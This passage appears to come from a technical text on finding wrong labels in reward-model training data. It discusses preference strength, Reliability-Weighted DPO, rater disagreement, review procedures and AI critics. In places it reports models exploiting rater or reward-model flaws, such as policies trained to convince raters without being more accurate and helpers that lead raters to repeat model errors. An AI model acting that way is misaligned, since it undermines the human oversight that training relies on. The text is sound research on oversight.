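A developer would like to find any wrong labels from raters before retraining. Several methods try to do this without asking raters again, by looking for labels that a trained model confidently contradicts. An adversarial search looks for the same contradictions, but there they count as the model's mistakes.

### Two treatments of one disputed pair

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, but the reward model scores B two points higher. In adversarial training, the developer assumes the model is wrong, keeps the label and may add copies of the pair so that it counts for more. In label cleaning, the developer assumes the rater is wrong and gives the pair less weight, removes it or reverses its label.

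The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss measures how hard the pair pushes the two scores at the next training step.

| Treatment | Push | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair alone | 0.88 | A, the rater's choice |
| Add two copies | 2.64 | A |
| Halve its weight | 0.44 | A |
| Remove it | 0 | Neither |
| Reverse the label | 0.12 | B, the model's choice |

Ordinary training already favors the first reading. If the model had scored the rater's preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the push would have been 0.12, about a seventh as strong.

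Either treatment can be the right one, since B may be the friendly answer that names no city or it may be "Canberra".

### Reversing labels by preference strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe an early method for cleaning reward models' training data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, changing only the order of the pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models. They called this average the preference strength.

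The preference strength was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, although the models had trained on those labels. In one example, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.86.

To test the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest preference strength did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the models.

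This is good evidence that many of the weakest labels were wrong, but GPT-4 had also cleaned the labels used to test the new models. If GPT-4 and the ten reward models shared a preference, perhaps for long answers, reversing a correct label would count as an improvement. Even according to GPT-4, reversing the 500 weakest labels would have corrected 418 and made 82 correct labels wrong.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO

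*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes a more cautious method. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers are scored using the policy's own probabilities, and an answer scores higher the more its probability has risen since training began.

Each pair gets a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the method models the probability of the rater's label as

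$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy's scores give to the rater's choice. At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the label carries no information, and at 0 the method reverses it.

Without some restraint, the best fit would reverse every label that the policy contradicts, so the method adds a penalty for lowering a weight. If $m = 2p - 1$, which runs from −1 for complete contradiction to 1 for complete agreement, the first update is

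$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge -\dfrac{\lambda}{2+\lambda} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\lambda(1-m)}{2|m|(1+\lambda)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much contradiction the method tolerates. For this step, the method divides the score differences by their typical spread, so that a given $\lambda$ stays equally strict as the policy's scores grow. Later updates lower the penalty on pairs that have already lost weight.

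In the language-model experiment, $\lambda$ was about 1.34. A pair kept its full weight unless the policy contradicted the label by more than 0.85 times the typical spread. At twice the spread, the weight fell to 0.66, and it then settled at about 0.64. Since a weight of 0.5 means no influence, such a pair kept less than a third of its normal influence. With these settings no weight could fall below about 0.54, so the method never reversed a label.

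When the policy disagrees with a label, which of them is wrong can't be determined from the labels alone. Luo and colleagues point out that a policy that ranked every pair backwards would fit the labels equally well if every weight were also reversed. Their method avoids this solution only because it penalises reversals and starts from ordinary DPO.

#### How much one label can reveal

Most pairs have one label, which limits any method of this kind. Suppose a developer knew exactly how strongly raters favour one answer over the other, and that half the labels had been reversed at random. The best possible guess about whether a particular label was one of them would still be wrong with probability

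$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the better answer's true lead. If raters prefer it by 70 to 30, the lead is 0.85 and the guess is wrong 30% of the time. A vote for the other answer may be a reversed label, or it may come from one of the 30 raters who really prefer it. With a lead of 5, the guess is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Finding every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires leads of at least about $\ln n$. For the roughly 20,000 pairs in the experiment, that is 9.9, so raters would have to favour the better answer by about 20,000 to 1, and few real comparisons are that clear.

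Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds nearly all the reversed labels in a simplified setting, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. In this setting, a pair's lead is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, the leads grow with the amount of data, and ordinary DPO has already learned roughly the right preference. The proof doesn't cover the settings they used for the language model.

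The method's weakness is its condition on the starting point. If the wrong labels follow some feature of the answers, ordinary DPO may learn that feature first, and the method then stays close to the wrong preference. In one simulation, Luo and colleagues concentrated the wrong labels on an irrelevant feature. With 20% of labels reversed, the preference DPO learned was 24 degrees away from the true one. Their method reduced the angle to 22 degrees, but training on correct labels would have reduced it to 9.

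The method did much better on careless mistakes. When labels were reversed only where one answer was clearly better, it flagged 95% of the wrong labels and less than 1% of the correct ones.

#### Results with 10% to 30% of labels reversed

In the language-model test, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed labels in UltraFeedback and trained a small Qwen model. They compared their method with plain DPO and with PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which treats each pair as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. PLC-DPO assesses each pair by measuring how far the policy's agreement with the label falls below average. If the policy usually agrees by 3 points, agreement by only 1 point counts as evidence against the label.

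The table gives each policy's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels. The last column gives the share of the labels flagged by Reliability-Weighted DPO that had actually been reversed.

| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 40% |
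| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 50% |

Both methods removed the damage that the reversed labels did to plain DPO, but probably not by finding the wrong labels. With 10% of labels reversed, Reliability-Weighted DPO flagged 31 of the 100 reversed pairs in every 1,000, along with 97 pairs that had not been reversed. PLC-DPO removed the damage equally well although, judging by its final model, its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would have by chance.

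Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. One explanation is that giving less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's own ranking improves the policy, whether or not those labels are wrong. The policies trained with these methods were also worse than DPO's at ranking the original test pairs. With 30% of labels reversed, Reliability-Weighted DPO ranked 61.2% of them correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO. Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the ten biases described earlier, judged which responses won, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect those biases.

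### Estimated error rates in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions contradict it strongly enough, and divides the number of flagged labels by the total.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels | Share flagged |
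|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues don't explain why the figures differ so widely. Raters are unlikely to be wrong 13 times as often in one dataset as in another, so the type of label is probably a better explanation. The analysis labeled each answer individually as good or bad. For the first three datasets, this label could come from a rating of the answer, such as its helpfulness from 0 to 4. The last two contain comparisons, so an answer's label presumably depended on whether it had won its comparison.

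A winning answer can be bad. For example, both answers to the request about attacking a bank gave harmful instructions, but the rater had to choose one. A model given only the winning answer will predict the label "bad", so Cleanlab may flag a comparison that the rater got right. If single answers contain no information about which one won, the predictions will differ from about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

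The estimated share of wrong labels also depends on the method. The ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF* contradicted about 25% of the Helpful-Harmless pairs, whereas Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels. A low estimate doesn't show that the labels are right. If a language model always overrates confident answers, its labels are consistent, and another model can learn to predict them, including the wrong ones, without contradicting them.

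Pan and colleagues' own cleaning method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. With 20% of labels reversed at random, this reduced the squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that this method too may fail if the wrong labels form a pattern that looks like a real preference.

### Disagreements in which neither rater is wrong

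All these methods assume that each pair has a correct label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the related assumption that disagreement among raters is mostly error. They examined MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

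The researchers then classified the causes in samples of these pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved style, length or an unclear request. One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In both cases, raters could prefer either answer without making a mistake, unless the instructions specify what the developer wants. H differs between raters here because nobody has fully defined V.

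When people disagree about which of two answers is better, adversarial training and reversing the label both do harm. The first gives extra weight to whichever opinion the rater happened to hold, and the second replaces it with the opposite opinion. It would be better to give such pairs little weight, but reward models' scores don't reliably identify them. Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap between the two answers' scores was slightly worse than chance at picking out these pairs.

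This is a problem for PLC-DPO, which treats a policy's near-average agreement as evidence of a tie. However, Cho and colleagues report that a check against human disagreement supported their sorting. Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a range of opinions instead of one score. Their best models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

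### Cleaning the results of an adversarial search

A successful adversarial search returns only pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the rater. If a developer used the same reward model to look for wrong labels in these pairs, it would flag every label as suspect. Reversing them all would make every label match the model's rankings, and retraining on them would mostly make the model more confident in its existing errors.

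A reward model's worst faults would produce its most confident corrections to raters' labels. Skywork, for example, gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question. A rater who rejects such an answer is clearly right, but the more the model overrates it, the more the rater's label looks like a mistake. Averaging ten models wouldn't help if they had all learned the same fault from the same data.

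It makes more sense to retrain the reward model first and clean the labels afterwards. If raters consistently reject repeated questions, the retrained model should learn this and stop contradicting them. A rater's isolated mistake would still stand out because the other labels don't support it.

But cleaning wouldn't remove a mistake that raters make consistently, and could make it worse. In the business-plan example, the search added 60 comparisons in which raters wrongly rejected the honest answer, and the reward model then scored flattery higher. The labels that conflict with its scores are the 70 correct ones, so reversing them would leave all 160 comparisons in favour of flattery. Reliability-Weighted DPO might leave the correct labels alone, because the model scores flattery only 0.25 higher, but it wouldn't fix the wrong ones either.

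Cleaning can help with some systematic errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to answer length to imitate raters who prefer short answers. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs with a particular kind of large gap, predicted the test labels better than other methods designed for wrong labels. However, the errors were planted, and the pairs didn't come from a search for the reward model's faults.

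### Information that can settle the dispute

As the earlier arithmetic showed, the better default depends on whether the raters or the reward model make fewer mistakes on the answers in question. Finding that out takes information beyond the disputed labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance of each label being wrong generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so its method uses a small set of labels known to be correct.

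The method estimates, for each answer, how likely it is that an error turned a good label bad or a bad label good. It adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar answers, then trains the reward model with a loss that accounts for the errors. In tests with simulated errors and 5% of the labels kept clean, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in HelpSteer's true labels. The best method that used no clean labels explained 29%, and ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average.

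Clean labels were not enough by themselves. On HelpSteer, eight other methods that used them explained an average of 16%, compared with 17% for twelve methods that did not. The test took its clean labels from the original dataset, but a developer would need a source more reliable than the usual raters.

A second rater can supply some of the missing information. In the earlier case, the first rater is right in 200 of 350 disagreements with the reward model, or 57%. If a second rater makes independent mistakes 20% of the time, the first rater is right in 84% of the disagreements where the second rater supports them, and the reward model is right in 75% of the rest. The second label adds nothing when both raters share a mistake, such as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

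A reward model trained on other people's labels can also help detect wrong labels. A developer could divide the raters into two groups, train a model on each group's labels, and use each model to check the other group's labels. A misconception confined to one group would show up as a disagreement between that group's labels and the other group's model. This is a stronger check than the one in *Secrets of RLHF*, which used ten models trained on the same labels, but it still misses mistakes that both groups make.

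Only an answer that a person or a program can check gives direct evidence of V. If checking every pair is impractical, a developer can check a random sample of the disputed ones. If the rater is wrong in 43 of 100, the true share is probably between 33% and 53%. That range is too close to half to justify trusting either side by default, so the developer would need to check each disputed pair. If the rater is wrong in only 5 of 100, the developer can keep the labels and retrain.

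## Helping raters judge the disputed cases

When neither the rater nor the reward model is clearly more reliable, people have to judge each disputed pair again. This helps only if the new raters don't repeat the first rater's mistake, so the review needs people or facts that the original rating lacked.

### A review procedure

A developer could organise the review in five steps.

1. Remove the reward model's score, the first rater's verdict and any sign of which answer the search produced. Show the two answers in random order.
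2. Mix the disputed pairs with planted pairs, whose right answers the developer already knows, and with a random sample of pairs on which the rater and the reward model agreed.
3. Give every pair to three raters who have not seen it before. Each rater judges it alone and records a reason and a level of confidence.
4. Send split votes, hesitant votes and any pair that turns on a fact to an expert or an outside check, such as a reference book or a program that runs the code.
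5. Send the sample of agreed pairs to the same experts and checks, even if all three raters were unanimous.

Raters who know that a pair came from a search for reward-model errors may assume that the high-scoring answer is the bad one. Hiding the score helps prevent this, and mixing in other pairs makes it harder to guess where a pair came from.

The planted pairs measure the raters' error rate, so the developer knows how far to trust the votes. The developer can make one by changing a detail in a checked answer, such as the year Canberra's site was chosen, from 1908 to 1927. The planted pairs have to be about as difficult as the disputed ones, since a rater who can spot gibberish may still miss a wrong date. The developer also needs a fairly large number of them. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, a test with 50 planted pairs could easily give an estimate anywhere from 10% to 30%.

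### What a majority vote can correct

If each of three raters is wrong with probability $h$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them or all three are wrong. The probability is

$$3h^2(1-h) + h^3$$

For an error rate of 20%, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%.

In the earlier example, 350 of 1,000 pairs were disputed. Keeping the first rater's labels would leave 150 of them wrong, using the reward model's would leave 200 wrong, and taking the majority vote of three new raters would leave about 36 wrong. At $1 per judgment, the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, the new ratings would cost about $1,050.

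But disputed pairs are probably harder than average, and voting helps less on hard pairs. If each rater is wrong 35% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 28% of the time. Once raters are wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single rater. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters accepted about 70% of the wrong answers from one of the trained policies. A majority of three such raters would accept about 78%.

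Voting can't correct a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose raters are still wrong on 20% of pairs, but a quarter of those errors come from beliefs every rater holds.

| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, a quarter of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5.7% |

Adding raters brings the error rate in the last column down toward 5% but never below it. By then, almost all the remaining mistakes are unanimous, so they look like the most reliable labels in the dataset.

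### Checking pairs that nobody disputes

If the reward model has learned a mistake that the raters share, it agrees with them and the pair is never reviewed as a disputed case. In this procedure, a reviewer can find such an error only in a random sample of agreed pairs, and only if the reviewer knows more than the raters did.

In the earlier arithmetic, two reward models were wrong equally often. The first agreed with the rater on 650 pairs, and both were wrong on 50 of them. The second agreed with the rater on 850 pairs, and both were wrong on 150 of them. If experts checked 100 agreed pairs for each model, they would expect to find about 8 errors for the first model and 18 for the second. Finding 18 would suggest that between 12% and 27% of all the agreed labels for that model were wrong, a range narrow enough to show a serious problem.

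### AI critics

Experts are scarce, so developers have tried giving ordinary raters help from a language model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a language model trained to write criticisms of answers, mostly computer programs. People inserted bugs into programs and described each bug, so the researchers knew where the errors were.

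CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. A search for disagreements could easily have missed these errors, since a reward model trained on the same ratings might also have scored the answers highly. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

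### Human and AI mistakes on the same questions

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways of combining people and AI. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person reach a verdict, as CriticGPT did. In hybridisation, the person and the AI system judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use. Both methods depend on people and AI making different mistakes.

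*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examines how different people's and models' mistakes are. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable answers, such as whether a chatbot was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. That verdict was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Both would probably do better on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose ones that were hard for models.

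The table gives the results per 1,000 questions, with the numbers that independent errors would have produced.

| Who was right | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 498 | 408 |
| Only the people | 127 | 217 |
| Only Sonnet | 155 | 245 |
| Neither | 220 | 130 |

When only one of the two was right, it was the people 45% of the time, so neither should be trusted by default. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have been right 78.0% of the time.

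The bottom row shows that people and Sonnet were both wrong on 220 questions in 1,000, more than the 130 expected by chance. They may not always have given the same wrong answer, and some questions may have been hard for everyone. But a reward model might well share even more of its raters' mistakes, because it is trained to predict their judgments, while Sonnet had not been trained to predict these people's answers.

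A second language model would have been less useful than the people. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the people's. This difference is a good reason to keep people in the review even when they are no more accurate than an LLM judge.

#### Help that made raters repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument, but did not see how confident Sonnet was in them. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

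| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Sonnet was wrong on 347 questions in 1,000. Raters got 127 of those right without help and about 71 right when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers. The study did not establish that the help caused the drop, but a drop this large would remove much of the benefit of using raters to find a model's mistakes.

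Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On questions about lying chatbots, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose a candidate. When the task was divided up for questions about different cultures, raters mostly reviewed Gemini's work, because Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance.

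The results varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. On one set of factual questions, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, although Sonnet could not search the web when it wrote them.

Hybridisation, which means choosing between the human's verdict and the AI's, did no better. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for making this choice across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two judges alone. The rules relied mainly on confidence, which is a weak sign of who is right, as it was in statistical label cleaning.

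### Experts who noticed errors but kept their ratings

Raters may resist bad advice better if they commit to a verdict before seeing the advice. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested this order with 12 people who had taught before. The raters watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

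The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with scores that were wrong by at least two points. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors. The final analysis used 26 of these errors, which gave the raters 312 chances in total to notice one.

Raters disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They noticed 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point ones. A reviewer would therefore miss most of the subtle errors in an AI helper's advice.

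Missing an error rarely led to a worse rating, because raters rarely changed their scores. After seeing a planted error, they revised 21% of their scores, or about 66, and moved only about 11 of those in the direction of the error. Having scored before they saw the advice protected them when they didn't recognise it as wrong.

The same reluctance to revise scores limited how much good advice could help. When the AI score was correct, raters revised only 17% of their scores. The average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on scores without planted errors. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against reference scores based only on the raters' first verdicts, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of that may have come from the raters' second chance to think.

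A review needs outside knowledge as well as more votes, because raters can all miss the same mistake. A video on meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I. DNA is copied earlier, before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI judge caught the error. Dong and colleagues called their raters experts, but experience in teaching doesn't imply knowledge of biology. In the review procedure, a disputed pair about meiosis should go to a biologist.

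### Simulated raters with known flaws

With real raters, researchers rarely know why a mistake happened. An experiment based on the word game Codenames avoided this problem by using computer programs as raters and giving each one a specific flaw. A language model learned to write clues that would lead a simulated player to pick as many of six good words as possible before picking any of four bad ones. The rater estimated how well each clue would do, and that estimate was the model's reward.

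One program ignored two of the good words, another ignored two of the bad words, and a third considered every word but underestimated how closely two of the bad ones matched the clue. The third program's error resembles that of a rater who reads the whole answer but misjudges it.

The researchers compared this direct scoring with a method that used a critic. The language model named the good words it was aiming for, and a second model tried to name a bad word that the player would pick first. The program only had to decide whether any criticism was valid. The researchers also repeated the training with an added incentive to find clues that a flawed program would overrate, much as Adv-RM rewards answers that one reward model overrates.

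The table gives the average number of good words that the simulated player actually found.

| Flaw in the simulated rater | Direct scoring | With critic | Direct scoring, added incentive | With critic, added incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.87 |
| Ignores two good words | 3.06 | 2.95 | 2.71 | 2.87 |
| Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 2.87 |
| Misjudges two bad words | 2.69 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 2.40 |

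The critic completely removed the effect of ignoring words, because the program no longer had to look for them. It did not remove the effect of misjudging words, because the program still had to decide whether each criticism was right. With a perfect rater, the critic made training less effective.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of this result, and a real rater's flaws are less tidy. It still suggests that disputed cases should be separated into errors the rater overlooked and errors the rater believes. A critic can help a rater who overlooked the wrong date in a long answer about Canberra. But a rater who firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may reject a correct criticism for the same reason that they accepted the wrong answer.

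### Reducing the helper's influence

An AI helper can make a review worse in two ways. It may share the reward model's flaws, especially if both come from the same language model. If both overrate confident answers, for example, the helper may persuade the rater to choose one, and the developer may then count the rater's verdict as independent support for the reward model. Training the helper to give advice that raters like could also make it more convincing without making it more accurate, as happened with the policies that Wen and colleagues trained.

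Several design changes should reduce these risks. The EduPanel results support asking raters for a verdict before showing them any help, and saving both that verdict and their final one. If many raters change their verdicts in the same direction, the developer can read the help they saw. EduPanel did not compare this order with showing the help first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The helper can also provide evidence without recommending an answer. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. For a dispute about Canberra, the helper might quote an official history of the site and leave the choice to the rater. The rater can check a quotation but would mostly have to take an argument about which answer is better on trust. Selective quotation could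 still mislead the rater, so the helper should look for evidence on both sides.

A helper from a different company than the reward model's may share fewer of its flaws, but the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that many shared flaws would remain. Developers can measure the problem by planting false advice, as Dong and colleagues did. Developers should also report separately how often raters correct the helper when it is wrong, because a large fall in those corrections may not show up in overall accuracy.

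### TASTE and the judgment of research proposals

Some disputes have no outside check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. There were no known right answers, so the preferences of ten AI safety researchers served as the labels. A low score could therefore mean that the model had poor judgment or that the labels were wrong.

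They collected the labels with a procedure much like the one above. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so researchers could not raise the measured agreement just by persuading their partners.

Across all levels of confidence, this agreement was 53% before the discussions, hardly better than chance, and 49% afterward, so discussion by itself did not make the labels more reliable. Among researchers who felt strongly confident, however, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing people when they had good reason to be confident.

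The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or an expert can fix such errors. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views on what makes a proposal valuable.

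The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed about 41% of the time.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

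Random errors in the labels can't explain most of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. If two people who make independent errors agree 77% of the time, each is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels, and a judge that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Random errors also can't lower a model's expected score below 50%, because completely random labels would give every model 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, though, a score within ten points of 50% could be luck.

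There is also direct evidence that the models were at fault. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The researchers had been instructed not to focus on this, and the models were given those instructions. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs written for a single question, a difference of only about three pairs.

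The labels have weaknesses too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which comes to about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field. If they shared a mistaken idea of what makes research promising, they would agree closely with each other, and a model with better judgment would score badly.

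Carrying out both proposals would be the closest thing to an outside check on one of these labels. The researchers modelled their proposals on human-written ones for four-month projects with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, carrying out one pair could cost $120,000 in computing alone, and which proposal was better might still depend on what people value in the results.
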